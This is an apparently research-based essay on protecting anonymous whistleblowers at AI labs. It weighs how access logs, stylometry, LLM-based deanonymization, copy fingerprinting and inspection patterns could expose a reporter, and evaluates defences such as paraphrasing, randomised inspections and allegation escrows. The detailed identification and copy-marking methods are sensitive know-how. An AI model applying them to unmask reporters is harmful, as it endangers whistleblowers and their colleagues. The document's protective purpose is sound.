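Information at a lab can also be widely shared. If the test result had gone to a channel that 900 staff read, the lab would start with 9.8 bits of uncertainty about who reported it, instead of 2.3. The analyst might be safer if she waited until someone presented the result to the whole safety department, because the lab would then have up to 120 other people to suspect. But waiting would be a poor choice if the model was about to be released, and a report that arrived the day after the presentation would suggest that its author had attended.

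She could also leave out the exact score and report only that the lab has withheld a test result, which the whole department might have heard about, but this would give the regulator less information.

Widely shared concerns also help, because earlier complaints then reveal less about who reported. Suppose three of the five people who opened the file had objected, instead of one, and the lab still considers an objector six times as likely to report. Each objector's probability is then 6/20, or 30%, half what it was when only one person had objected. The effective set size rises from 3.4 to 4. If all five had objected, each would be back at 20%.

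The leading labs seem to have many potential objectors. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely, and that some insiders wanted to stop training new models entirely. A lab that looked for the source of a complaint like that would find many people who agreed with it. But this protects someone who reports a general worry much better than someone who reports a particular fact. Although hundreds of colleagues may share the analyst's opinion of the model, only four others have opened the file.

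### Suspicion of innocent colleagues

If the lab punishes its most likely suspect on a 60% probability, it will punish the wrong person four times out of ten. If it suspects all five equally and picks one, it will be wrong four times out of five. It could also investigate everyone, as Winner's agency did when it examined the computers of five people who had leaked nothing.

The clue that singled out Winner could easily have pointed to someone else. If one in 20 employees at an organisation has emailed a certain news outlet for some harmless reason, such as to ask about a podcast, the chance that at least one of five innocent suspects has done so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. If the real source had never emailed the outlet, an innocent person who had might have become the main suspect.

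An access log can also mislead investigators, because it shows who opened a file but not who heard about it. If one of the five mentioned the test score over lunch and a colleague reported it, the lab would calculate 2.3 bits of uncertainty over a list of five people that didn't include the reporter.

The people most at risk from a colleague's anonymous report are those who have already objected openly. If the analyst kept quiet at work and then wrote to the regulator, most of the suspicion would fall on the colleague who had complained to a manager. The analyst can't warn her without giving herself away. If the lab punished the colleague, others would learn not to object, and the next person to speak up would stand out even more.

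If reports carry scope tags, which a phone calculates from a secret in the holder's credential, an innocent colleague could clear her name by proving that her tag doesn't match the one on the report. But the lab could then ask all five people for the same proof, and whoever refused would look guilty. A scheme that makes such proofs impossible leaves the four colleagues under suspicion, but it also means the lab can't demand one from the analyst.

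Restricting attempts to identify a reporter would protect both her and her colleagues. Barclays' policy allowed the bank to identify an anonymous whistleblower only if its whistleblowing team had found the allegations to be both false and malicious, and in practice the compliance department made that decision. After the Staley case, regulators also required the bank to report any such attempts to them every year, according to the Bank of England. That requirement lasted until the end of 2020. California's SB 53 does not explicitly ban trying to identify a reporter, but an AI lab could voluntarily adopt a rule like Barclays'. The lab would have to apply the rule to its security team as well as its managers, since a routine leak investigation could expose a safety reporter before anyone had read her report.

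## Can the writing or the documents identify the reporter?

Besides the credential, the analyst's report contains her writing style, facts she knows and perhaps a document. Her employer can compare all three with its own records.

### Comparing writing styles

Authorship attribution means working out who wrote a text by comparing it with texts by known authors. *AIDBench* (2024) distinguishes cases in which the author is certainly on a list of suspects from cases in which she may not be. Unlike a stranger searching the internet, the example lab can draw up a list from its access log, and it already has every suspect's emails and chat messages.

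The comparison relies on habits that writers seldom notice. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) measured features such as average sentence length, number of punctuation marks, use of common words like "the" and "is", and the share of words that appear only once. A language model then used these figures to judge whether two news articles had the same author.

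Even weak evidence of this kind can make one person a much stronger suspect when the group is small. Suppose the analyst is four times as likely as any one of her colleagues to write in the report's style. Among 3,000 suspects who were equally likely beforehand, this would raise the probability that she wrote the report from 0.03% to only 0.13%. Among the five people who opened the test result, the probability would rise from 20% to 50%.

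The employer's archive of employees' writing makes the evidence of authorship stronger. Zhang and Zhang tested whether their system could pick out one journalist's articles from a set in which half were by other people. They scored it with F1, which combines precision (how often a match is right) and recall (the share of true matches the system finds) into a number from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.674 with ten sample articles by the journalist to 0.827 with 500, and most of the gain came from the first 300. When the system had to find candidates on the web, its list of 20 names included the right journalist only 1.2% of the time.

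Even a short list of suspects is of little use without samples of their writing. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models a blog post and a list of bloggers, but none of the bloggers' other writing. The best model was right 43% of the time with three candidates and 8% with 15, little better than guessing. They cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 received one sample from each candidate and scored 0.84.

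The closest test to the example lab's situation used emails from Enron, an energy company whose internal messages became public after it collapsed. *Privacy-Preserving Text Sanitization for Distributed Agents Collaboration via Disentangled Representations* (2026) reports that a simple word-counting program scored 0.825 at telling seven Enron writers apart, while guessing would score 0.143. Identifying the lab's reporter would be somewhat harder, because people write differently to a regulator than to a colleague. Enron's staff may also have written about different subjects, whereas an evaluations team shares its vocabulary.

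### Naming an author from a single text

The newest models may not need writing samples if the author has published a lot, because they can learn her style during training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues tested this in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), using 15,136 peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews without web search or a list of suspects.

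With a list of 3,672 reviewers, the model got 76% right on a sample of 2,000 reviews. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so the highest possible score was 84%.

The model named the reviewer for 76% of the reviews by people it rated as very familiar, but for none of those by people unfamiliar to the model. This puts many AI lab staff at risk, because they publish at the same conferences. An outsider using a chatbot is much less likely to identify an engineer who has never published. Her employer has a better chance, because it could give the model her internal messages.

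A model can also name the wrong member of a close group. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper found that Claude Opus 4.7 could name her from 125 words of an unpublished draft (*I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, The Argument). It couldn't name a friend of hers who had little public writing, but guessed two other people in the same chat group, including Piper. Teammates who talk every day may pick up each other's phrases too. Piper also found that the model's explanations for its correct guesses were often nonsense, so a persuasive explanation should not make an investigator more confident in a guess.

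### Identifying someone from the facts she mentions

Disguising the analyst's writing style would not hide what she knows. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after removing some identifying details. Of the 125 scientists interviewed, 24 discussed published research. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a language model with web search to match six of those 24 interviews to specific publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

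Some of the publications were theses, which have only one author. Others narrowed the search to a group of co-authors. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and called its redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) identified nine scientists in the same interviews. They also tested their method on users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their real names. They removed the names and links, then checked whether a model could work out who the users were. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 artificial interviews based on real people so that they would know every correct answer.

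| Test | Possible authors | Information available | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, scientists | Anyone with published research | Interview and web search | 6 of 24 | 6 of the 7 strongest matches |
| Lermen and colleagues, scientists | Anyone with published research | Interview and web search | 9 of 33 | 82% |
| Lermen and colleagues, Hacker News | Anyone online | Summary of a user's posts and web search | 67% of 338 | 90% |
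| Lermen and colleagues, LinkedIn profiles | 89,000 Hacker News accounts | Profile and summaries of the accounts | About 55% of 987 | 90% |
| Wen and Li | Anyone online | Artificial interview and web search | 47–48% of 822 for the best five set-ups | 89–97% for confident answers from six set-ups |
| Desai and colleagues | Anyone | One peer review, no search | 55% of 15,136 | About the same, as the model nearly always named someone |

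These figures probably overstate the risk to an average person, because most of the tests involved people who had revealed a lot about themselves online. When Wen and Li searched all 1,250 Anthropic interviews, they found only 43 matches that passed their checks, or 3.4%. Nobody has confirmed the matches with the participants.

Style is hard to separate completely from facts, but two experiments help. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave a model only a paper's title and abstract and asked it to pick the author from five experts in the same field. It chose correctly 42% of the time, while human researchers did so 11% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The model did much better when the other four candidates worked in unrelated fields, so it was relying heavily on subject matter.

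Desai and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 34 new papers. When they gave it five keywords and asked who worked on the topic, it named one of the authors 12% of the time. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. When they gave it the full text and asked who wrote it, it was right 76% of the time. The full text contains more of the authors' style, but also more facts.

Each extra fact makes identification easier. Lermen and colleagues tried to match people's comments in one film forum with their comments in others. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of people who mentioned only one film in both places and 48% of those who mentioned ten or more. The analyst's employer wouldn't need to search the web for such overlaps, because it can search its own files for the facts and check who opened those files.

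### Does rewriting the report help?

The obvious defence is to have a language model rewrite the report, but this hides style better than it hides facts. Desai and colleagues asked Gemini 4 Argon to disguise the author's style while keeping the meaning. On a separate set of private peer reviews, two models' success rate at identifying the author fell from about 41% to 15%. On research papers, where the subject reveals more about who wrote them, Opus 5.5's success rate fell only from 35% to 31%.

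Asking a language model for a paraphrase does little against an employer who already has a suspect. In Zhang and Zhang's test with one known journalist, paraphrasing lowered the F1 score for identifying the author from 0.827 to 0.762. When they told the model which writing habits had identified the author, the score fell to 0.561, close to guessing. The analyst could do the same by comparing her draft with her old emails and listing the habits to change.

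Rewriting can also make the writer easier to identify. On the Enron emails, a tool called JAMDEC barely changed the score, and one setting of another tool, StyleRemix, raised it from 0.825 to 0.970. The paper's own method reduced the score to 0.221, but the analyst would have no easy way to tell whether her tool had worked.

Imitating a colleague's style would be a worse idea. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) found that these methods still work against LLM imitations, and a successful imitation would direct suspicion at the colleague.

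Wen and Li tested defences against identification by facts on 143 of their artificial interviews, each already solved by at least one model. The accuracy figures are averages over 12 model set-ups.

| Change to the interview | Share of text changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% |
| Hide names of people, places and organisations | 0.4% | 62% |
| Hide names and paraphrase | 1.5% | 46% |
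| Remove the most identifying phrases | 2.6% | 35% |
| Replace true details with false ones | 0.9% | 34% |

Hiding names gave little protection because ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a length of time, were enough to identify someone. Adding false details worked best, although several models treated them as transcription errors and still found the right person. A reporter can't use this method because invented details would make a safety report worthless. Removing phrases worked almost as well, but the regulator may need the phrases that are most identifying.

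*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) found a similar conflict with differential privacy, a mathematical method that adds randomness to hide individuals. The method reduced the risk somewhat but made the text much less useful.

A rewrite can also change the meaning. "The lab withheld the result" might become "the lab delayed the result", which is a different accusation. Zhang and Zhang checked their rewrites with an automatic measure of similarity, which might miss a change that small, so the analyst has to check every sentence herself.

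She also needs to be careful about where she runs the model. If she pastes her draft into her employer's AI service, the service may record her account, the time and the whole text, which would be much stronger evidence than her punctuation. A personal account may not help if her employer runs the service, because an OpenAI employee who used ChatGPT at home would still be sending her draft to OpenAI. Desai and colleagues also saw the coding tool Claude Code quote the account holder's email address when they asked it who had written a text. Running an open-weight model offline on her own computer would avoid these problems.

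### Hidden marks in documents

A document can identify the analyst even if she didn't write it. A word-processor file may store the names of people who edited it and the times of their changes, and a photo may record the phone model and location. Software can remove this metadata. Many colour laser printers add tiny yellow dots to each page that encode the printer's serial number and the time of printing. The lab could look up that time in its print records and see who was using the printer.

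The lab can also give each reader a slightly different copy. If one sentence contains either "about" or "around", another has either "do not" or "don't", and a comma appears in only some copies, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible versions. Three such differences would therefore be enough to tell apart the five people who opened the test result. Four would be enough for the 12 members of the evaluations team, and twelve for all 3,000 staff.

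If someone quoted a sentence containing only one of the three differences, the lab would still have four suspects out of eight. The lab could avoid this by repeating the pattern in every paragraph. A language model could produce the different versions in seconds.

Retyping the document removes the metadata and the yellow dots but keeps the wording. If the analyst describes the document in her own words, the facts she includes could still identify her. For example, if one copy gave the test score as 71.32% and another as 71.34%, even a handwritten note of the score could show whose copy it came from. She could compare her copy with a colleague's to look for differences, but then the colleague would know that she was interested in the document.

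A mark identifies only the copy that was leaked, so if the analyst had photographed the document on a colleague's screen, the lab would suspect the colleague.

The recipient can help by keeping the document private. A journalist who wants a company to comment can describe the contents in general terms without sharing the document itself. In the Winner case, the news outlet sent a copy.

### Giving the recipient enough to check

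The safest report for the analyst would contain almost no detail, but the regulator could do little with it. For interviews, *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) suggests keeping the details of the main topic and making everything else more general. In the analyst's report, the main topic is which test the lab ran and what it concealed. She could leave out how she found the result, which meetings she attended and what her manager told her. The exact score is a harder choice because it is also her best evidence.

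#### Structured forms

A form with fixed answers removes nearly all traces of style and limits how much the analyst can reveal. Five questions with four possible answers each allow 4⁵ = 1,024 reports, so the answers can carry at most 10 bits of information. Even if each answer narrowed the search as much as possible, about three of the 3,000 staff would remain on average. But if the lab has already used its access log to narrow the search to five people, it needs only 2.3 more bits to identify one of them, so the form does not guarantee the analyst's safety.

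Forms also work badly for unexpected problems. If none of the options described a concealed test result, the analyst would have to choose "other" and explain it in her own words.

#### A lawyer's summary

A lawyer could interview the analyst and write the report for her. This would hide her style, and the lawyer could decide which facts the regulator needs and answer its questions later. The analyst wouldn't be anonymous to the lawyer, who would only keep her identity confidential, so she should choose one who doesn't work for the lab. She should still read the report, because a lawyer may misunderstand a technical test. If she attaches a credential proof tied to the text, she must create it after the lawyer finishes editing.

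The summary would still contain the facts, so a lawyer who included the exact score would expose her as surely as if she had written it herself.

#### Pointing to a record

If the regulator can demand documents, the analyst may not need to send any evidence. She could write: "Ask for the results of every biological-weapons test on the newest model between July and September, and compare them with the published safety report." This message contains no scores or documents and very little of her writing style. The regulator also gets better evidence, because the lab can't easily dismiss its own records as forgeries.

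Journalists can't use this approach because they have no power to demand the records. It also fails if the lab has deleted the records or hands over an incomplete set. The analyst could therefore withhold the exact score at first and send it through the regulator's inbox only if the lab denied that the test took place.

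## Can randomised investigations or joint reports hide a single reporter?

Suppose the analyst sends no documents and only tells the regulator which records to demand. A week later, inspectors arrive at the example lab. If the regulator inspects labs only after a report, the lab knows that someone reported it. It can start its search with the five people who opened the test result, however well the analyst's credential hid her name.

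The lab would learn less if inspections also happened for other reasons. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any month that somebody reports the lab. The regulator always inspects after a report, and it also inspects in 20% of the months without one. When inspectors arrive, the probability that somebody reported is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 21%.

If the lab suspects each of the five equally, it would put the chance that the analyst reported at about 4%, compared with 20% if every inspection followed a report.

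A regulator can create this kind of doubt by choosing some inspections at random. Another approach is to hold each report until a colleague makes a similar one, so that nobody has to come forward alone.

### Limiting what a lab can learn from inspections

Richter and Kusner calculate how much randomness a regulator would need. In their model, the opponent is the inspected organisation. It knows exactly how the regulator chooses whom to inspect, and it may know about every report except one. It watches the whole sequence of inspections and tries to work out whether that report exists.

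The guarantee is a form of differential privacy. If the analyst reports, the probability of any pattern of inspections is at most δ higher than it would be if the analyst had kept quiet and everything else were the same.

Suppose the lab decides to conclude that she reported whenever it sees a certain pattern. It will be right in some share of the worlds where she did report (true alarms) and wrong in some share of those where she didn't (false alarms). The guarantee means that the true alarm rate can exceed the false alarm rate by at most δ. If the lab starts out thinking there is an even chance that she reported, its probability of judging correctly is

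½ × true alarm rate + ½ × (1 − false alarm rate) ≤ ½ + δ/2.

With δ = 0.1, watching the inspections can raise the lab's accuracy in guessing whether she reported from 50% to at most 55%. The possible gain is largest when the lab starts at even odds. If the lab starts with a 20% suspicion that she reported, it would be right 80% of the time by always assuming she didn't, and the inspections could raise this to at most 82%.

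The limit applies to the entire sequence, so the lab gains nothing extra by watching for years. But it protects each report separately, so if the analyst reports three times, the lab's possible gain triples to 15 percentage points. A regulator would need to set δ at about 0.033 to keep the gain to 5 points for people who report up to three times.

### Choosing labs at random

A regulator that always inspected the lab with the most reports would give a reporter almost no protection. With five labs and no reports, each lab has a 20% chance of being inspected next. A single report would raise the reported lab's chance to 100%, so δ would have to be at least 0.8.

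One remedy is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. Each time the regulator chooses a lab to inspect, it ignores the reports with probability p and picks a lab at random. Otherwise it picks the lab with the most reports.

Suppose the analyst's report is the only one. Her lab's chance of an inspection is (1 − p) + p/5, compared with 1/5 if she had kept quiet. The difference is 0.8 × (1 − p), which must not exceed δ. With δ = 0.1, p has to be at least 87.5%. The regulator would then miss the most-reported lab at least 0.875 × 4/5 = 70% of the time, compared with 80% if it chose at random.

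Even these are best-case figures. The setting that Richter and Kusner proved safe for any number of inspections is about 98% random and misses the most-reported lab 78% of the time. The method is also no better at finding a lab with a hundred reports than a lab with one, because it ignores the reports equally often in both cases.

### Adding noise to the report counts

In Richter and Kusner's own method, the regulator counts the reports about each lab since that lab's last inspection. It adds random noise to every count, inspects the lab with the highest noisy total, and then resets that lab's count to zero. If one lab has many more reports than the others, the noise is unlikely to change which lab is inspected.

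The noise has to protect a report through a long series of decisions. The method coordinates the noise from one decision to the next, so it needs to grow only very slowly with the length of the series. With δ = 0.1, the noise added at each step has a standard deviation of about 4.0 reports for a single decision, 6.3 for a series of 100 and 7.2 for a series of 1,000.

For C labs, the chance of missing the one with the most reports is at most

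(C − 1) × Φ(−g / (√2 × σ))

where g is its lead over every other lab, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a value. (In a longer series, noise left over from earlier steps can add to the lead or reduce it.)

With five labs, one decision and δ = 0.1, the formula gives a limit of 4 × 0.038, or about 15%, when the lead is ten reports. When the lead is one report, it gives 4 × 0.43, which is more than 100% and so sets no limit.

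#### When a lab generates few reports

A more complicated method would not solve the problem of a single report, because the guarantee requires that one report change the chance of any inspection by at most δ. If each of five labs starts with a 20% chance of being inspected, no method with δ = 0.1 can raise that chance above 30% in response to the analyst's report, and the noisy counts would raise it only to about 26%. She would be well hidden, but mostly because the regulator would hardly react to her report.

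Ten reports could have a large effect, but AI labs may not generate that many. AIWI counted only sixteen anonymous disclosures through journalists in about a year, across all companies. Regulators may receive more reports than that, but one lab would still rarely lead the others by ten. Richter and Kusner had no real-world data. In their main simulation, 50 organisations generated about 11 reports between inspections, and the method almost always chose the most-reported one.

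The method also gives a detailed account of a concealed weapons test the same weight as a vague complaint. The regulator could accept a higher δ to respond more strongly to a single report. With δ = 0.5, it could raise the lab's chance of inspection from 20% to 70%, but a lab that already thought a report was as likely as not might then judge correctly whether there was one up to 75% of the time.

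#### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only what the lab can infer from which organisations the regulator inspects and when. Richter and Kusner state that it doesn't protect against leaks from access logs, non-anonymous reporting channels or inspections with too narrow a scope, or against retaliation based on other information.

Much of the danger to the analyst falls within these exclusions. Even if the regulator chose her lab at random, inspectors who asked for the concealed file by name would still expose her.

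Richter and Kusner allow a regulator to treat a single team or product as a separate inspection target. This would make inspections cheaper, but each target would attract fewer reports. An unexpected inspection of a 12-person team would also give the lab a short list of suspects.

### Why some inspections must happen without a report

The economists Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) reached a similar conclusion in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, which models an authority, an official who may be corrupt, and a witness. The authority announces how often it will intervene after a complaint and how often without one. The official can't see whether the witness complained, so he then threatens to punish the witness if the authority intervenes.

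If the authority intervenes only after complaints, the official can threaten something terrible and never have to carry it out, because the witness stays silent and no intervention follows. If the authority sometimes intervenes without a complaint, the official must either punish a witness who said nothing, which also harms him, or do nothing and lose his credibility. The published version, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), concludes that authorities which respond too strongly to information "shut down communication channels".

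This also means that a regulator can't assume labs are safe because nobody has reported a problem, since staff may be too frightened to report one. Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend starting with enough deniability to get people to complain, and then intervening more often while keeping the same ratio between the intervention rates with and without a complaint. For example, a regulator might inspect 20% of the labs that someone has reported and 10% of the others. Once reports arrive, it could double both rates, to 40% and 20%. An inspection would still be twice as likely at a reported lab, so it would reveal no more than before about whether someone had reported it.

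The ratio shows a weakness in a guarantee based on δ, which limits the difference between two probabilities. Suppose the regulator oversees 100 companies, each with a 1% chance of being inspected next. With δ = 0.1, one report could in principle raise a company's chance to 11%. An inspection would then be eleven times as likely if someone had reported, and a company that had suspected a report with 5% probability would raise that to 37% after being inspected. The guarantee permits this because a company is so rarely inspected that it seldom gets to draw this conclusion, but that would not comfort a reporter whose company was inspected. With five labs, each starting with a 20% chance, the same δ allows a rise only to 30%, and the same 5% suspicion would grow to about 7%.

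### Routine inspections as cover

There are few leading AI labs, so a regulator could inspect all of them on a schedule. If it visited five labs every quarter, it would carry out 20 inspections a year, and nobody could tell from the date of a visit whether anyone had reported. In Richter and Kusner's terms, δ would be zero. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Muço (2019) suggests that random audits might encourage people to come forward by giving them plausible deniability and by making it more likely that someone will listen, and scheduled inspections could do both.

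The analyst's report would then affect what inspectors read, but not when they came or what they asked for. They could make the same request at every lab, asking for copies to take away of the results of all dangerous-capability tests from the past quarter. Back at their own office, they could turn straight to the test she had mentioned.

This protection would weaken once the inspectors started asking questions. If they collected 400 test results and asked about only one, the lab would wonder why. The inspectors could ask about several others too, including some that nobody had reported. If the concealed result plainly contradicted the lab's published safety report, they could also truthfully say that comparing the two had revealed the problem.

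The main drawbacks are that inspectors would have to collect far more records than they needed and that a report would wait about six weeks on average for the next quarterly visit. The regulator would also need the legal power to demand these records without first showing grounds for suspicion.

### Garbled surveys in Bangladeshi garment factories

The best field evidence that deniability makes people more willing to report comes from a survey about harassment. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 2,245 workers by phone at two plants of a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer and asked whether their supervisors had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

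For about half of the workers, the interviewers recorded the answers as given. For the others, the survey system changed 20% of the "no" answers to "yes" and left every "yes" unchanged. The interviewers explained this to them beforehand. A supervisor who saw a "yes" recorded for one of these workers would not have been able to tell whether the worker had given that answer.

| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Increase with altered answers |
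|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points (45%) |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points (290%) |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points (271%) |

The researchers could still estimate how many workers had complained, because they knew how many answers the system had changed. If R is the recorded share of "yes" answers, the real share is (R − 0.2) / 0.8, so a recorded share of 26% would mean a real share of 7.5%. They estimated a rate of 7.7% for sexual harassment, at which a recorded "yes" had only a 29% chance of being a real complaint.

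They preferred this to the original form of randomised response, in which the respondent privately rolls a die and says "yes" on certain numbers regardless of the truth. People often ignore that instruction when "yes" is the embarrassing answer, and then a "yes" no longer has an innocent explanation. Letting the survey system change the answers avoids this, but respondents have to trust whoever runs it. The researchers also had to discard 101 interviews because one interviewer hadn't followed the procedure for entering answers.

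Two other changes had no significant effect on reporting overall. In one, the interviewers spent longer building rapport, and in the other they didn't ask for the worker's team or supervisor. Removing identifying details may therefore not be enough to persuade people that they are safe, which is a risk for anonymous credentials. But the workers knew that the survey had reached them on their own phones, whereas a credential can hide a reporter's name from the start. The interviewers also told workers in the altered-answer group that the system made it safe to report a problem, so some may have responded to that reassurance rather than to the deniability.

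#### Using the method at a lab

Suppose the example lab's regulator asked all 3,000 staff whether they knew of a concealed test result, and independently changed each "no" to "yes" with a probability of 20%. It would expect about 600 false "yes" answers, but chance could easily make the number 40 higher or lower. The survey could detect a concern that 10% of the staff shared, but five real "yes" answers would be too few to distinguish from this random variation.

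The regulator could do better by deciding in advance which 600 people's answers to record as "yes". If all five who knew told the truth, the total would be about 604. Each "yes" would have less than a 1% chance of being real, yet the regulator could tell from the total that a few people had something to report. However, six people who misread the question would have the same effect.

Boudreau and colleagues used a version of this within teams, and they acknowledge that it protects workers less if the data leak. If the regulator always changed exactly two answers on the 12-person evaluations team to "yes", a third "yes" would prove that someone on the team had really complained. If each answer were changed independently, a third "yes" could easily be false, so neither the regulator nor someone reading leaked data could rely on it.

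This kind of survey also collects no details, so a regulator could learn from it that a lab deserved a closer look but not which records to read. It might work best as another reason for inspections, because a lab that knew of the survey could not be sure that an individual report had prompted an inspection.

### Waiting for a colleague to report

An allegation escrow keeps a report secret until other people make matching ones. The best-known example is Callisto, a nonprofit service for survivors of sexual assault at American colleges. In an earlier version, a student could ask the system to send her report to her college only if another student named the same person, according to Callisto's *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault*. The current version, Callisto Vault, offers confidential legal counselling whether or not the survivor reports. It has been open to every college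 in the United States since autumn 2023, according to Callisto's *Our Impact*, and has found cases in which three or more survivors named the same perpetrator.

*Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) cites early figures showing that survivors who visited their college's Callisto website were five times as likely to report as those who didn't, and that the average time before a student reported fell from 11 months to 4. The comparison may exaggerate the website's effect, because someone who looks for a reporting website is probably already considering a report.

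#### Psst's escrow

Psst, the nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, offers something similar to technology workers. A worker can ask Psst to keep her information encrypted until there is a match, send it to a lawyer immediately, or save it privately as a dated record in case she needs it later. Psst had five employees and a network of outside lawyers in August 2025, according to Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*.

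As of December 2025, Psst's lawyers looked for matching submissions by hand. Workers could label their information with the organisation, the department and the type of concern. When the labels matched, a lawyer decrypted the submissions to check them, then contacted each person separately without telling either who the other was. Workers who chose to be matched had to leave contact details and trust the lawyers not to read their submissions before the labels matched, so they had confidentiality more than anonymity.

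The Applied Social Media Lab at Harvard has built a prototype, called the Rendezvous Protocol, that would do the matching automatically. Trapp describes how it works:

1. The analyst's device encrypts her report so that only the chosen recipient, such as a lawyer at Psst or a journalist, can read it.
2. The device splits the encrypted report into fragments and sends them to servers that different organisations run. It also sends a label and a credential showing where she works.
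3. The servers keep the fragments until enough reports with the same label have arrived.
4. Each server then releases its fragments to the recipient, who combines them and decrypts the reports.

A simple form of secret sharing shows how a fragment can be useless by itself. To hide the number 7, pick a random slope, such as 3, and draw the line y = 7 + 3x. Give the first server the height of the line at x = 1, which is 10, the second the height at x = 2, which is 13, and the third the height at x = 3, which is 16. Any two servers can draw the line and find that it starts at 7. One server alone knows a single point, and lines through that point can start anywhere. The system also survives the loss of one server. (Real schemes use remainders after division by a large prime, so that even the size of a fragment reveals nothing.)

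If enough servers colluded, they could assemble the analyst's report early, but it would still be encrypted, and they would need the recipient's help to read it. The lab also explored running the matching program inside a protected part of the processor that even the computer's owner can't inspect. That would require trusting the processor's manufacturer, and some manufacturers have a history of security flaws.

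#### Choosing what counts as a match

According to the Applied Social Media Lab, two reports match if they concern the same company and the same type of issue, such as "AI safety". This test is very loose. If the analyst reported the concealed test result and a colleague reported a theft of model weights, the system would release both reports, even though neither supported the other.

A more specific label, such as the name of the test, would avoid false matches, but two people might describe the same event differently, and then their reports would never match. A server that could read the label would also learn what the report was about before anyone else came forward.

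#### Stopping one person from posing as two

An escrow must be able to check that matching reports come from different people. Otherwise, the analyst could send her report twice to trigger its release, and the recipient would believe that two employees had come forward. An ordinary anonymous credential would let her do this, because two proofs of employment from one person look exactly like proofs from two people.

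The accused can exploit the same weakness. *Cryptography for #MeToo* (Kuykendall, Krawczyk and Rabin, 2019) gives the example of Bob, who wants to know whether anyone has accused him. If the system releases accusations once there are three, he accuses himself twice under false identities. If it then contacts those identities about a match, he knows someone else had already accused him. The example lab's security team could use the same method against the analyst with a single employee's credential.

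The credential therefore needs a scope tag, the value that stays the same for one holder in one context. If the scope is "escrow reports about AI safety at the example lab", each employee has exactly one tag. The servers can reject any report that repeats a tag, and so count people without identifying them.

A scope tag can't stop the lab from using two different people. It could ask a loyal manager to submit a false report with his own valid credential. If the escrow needed two reports and the analyst had already made one, his would complete the match. Even if the recipient never told him her name, he would learn that somebody else had reported, and the lab could begin looking for that person. Requiring more reports would not help much, because the lab could ask more loyal managers to do the same.

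Arun et al. and Kuykendall et al. both try to deter this by tying each report to a real identity. Several servers acting together can recover the identities once there is a match, so a false accuser risks exposure and punishment. But the analyst would then be anonymous only until the match, when whoever received the reports would learn her name. The deterrent also works only if someone would punish the manager. A lab that had asked him to file the report would not punish him, so the regulator would have to be able to penalise the lab.

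#### Hiding the use of the escrow

An escrow can expose a reporter before any match if someone can see when she used it. Kuykendall and colleagues found that Callisto's published protocol revealed to one of the servers when each person made an accusation, because accusers had to log in to that server.

Arun and colleagues suggest that companies ask all employees to register when they join. Their servers also submit fake reports at random times, which outsiders can't tell from real ones.

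The design lets each person set a threshold, which is the minimum number of matching reports, including her own, that the system must release together. Suppose three people choose thresholds of two, three and five. The system releases nothing. Three reports are too few for the person who chose five, and without hers, the remaining two are too few for the person who chose three. That leaves the person who chose two with no one to report alongside. If a fourth person reports with a threshold of three, the system releases the reports with thresholds of two, three and three, and keeps holding the one with a threshold of five.

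### Does a second reporter make the first one safer?

Semafor writes that speaking out as a group better protects individuals' identities. This is plausible when many people know about a problem, but in a small team it can expose them more. If the example lab learns that one of five people reported, each has a 20% chance of being the reporter. If it also knows that the escrow releases reports only in pairs, it can infer that at least two of the five reported, which raises the probability for each to at least 40%.

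Joint reports also help because a company would find it harder to dismiss two matching accounts as one unhappy employee's fantasy, and because punishing two people looks more like retaliation. But Arun and colleagues doubt that one or two supporters are enough for someone accusing her own employer, and suggest that a threshold of 50 or even 500 might be more appropriate. A report about a test result that only five people have seen could not reach either threshold.

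The second report may also never come. Suppose that each of the five would report with a probability of 20%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The chance that at least two do is

1 − 0.8⁵ − 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ = 26%.

| People who know | Chance that each reports | Disclosure if one report is enough | If two are needed | If three are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
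| 5 | 20% | 67% | 26% | 6% |
| 5 | 40% | 92% | 66% | 32% |
| 12 | 20% | 93% | 73% | 44% |

The escrow might make people more willing to report, since none of them would have to go first. To bring the chance of disclosure back to 67%, it would have to raise each person's chance of reporting from 20% to about 40%. Callisto's early figures suggest that an effect this large is possible, but they come from sexual assault reporting, where a serial offender may have many victims over the years. The number of people who know about a concealed test may never grow.

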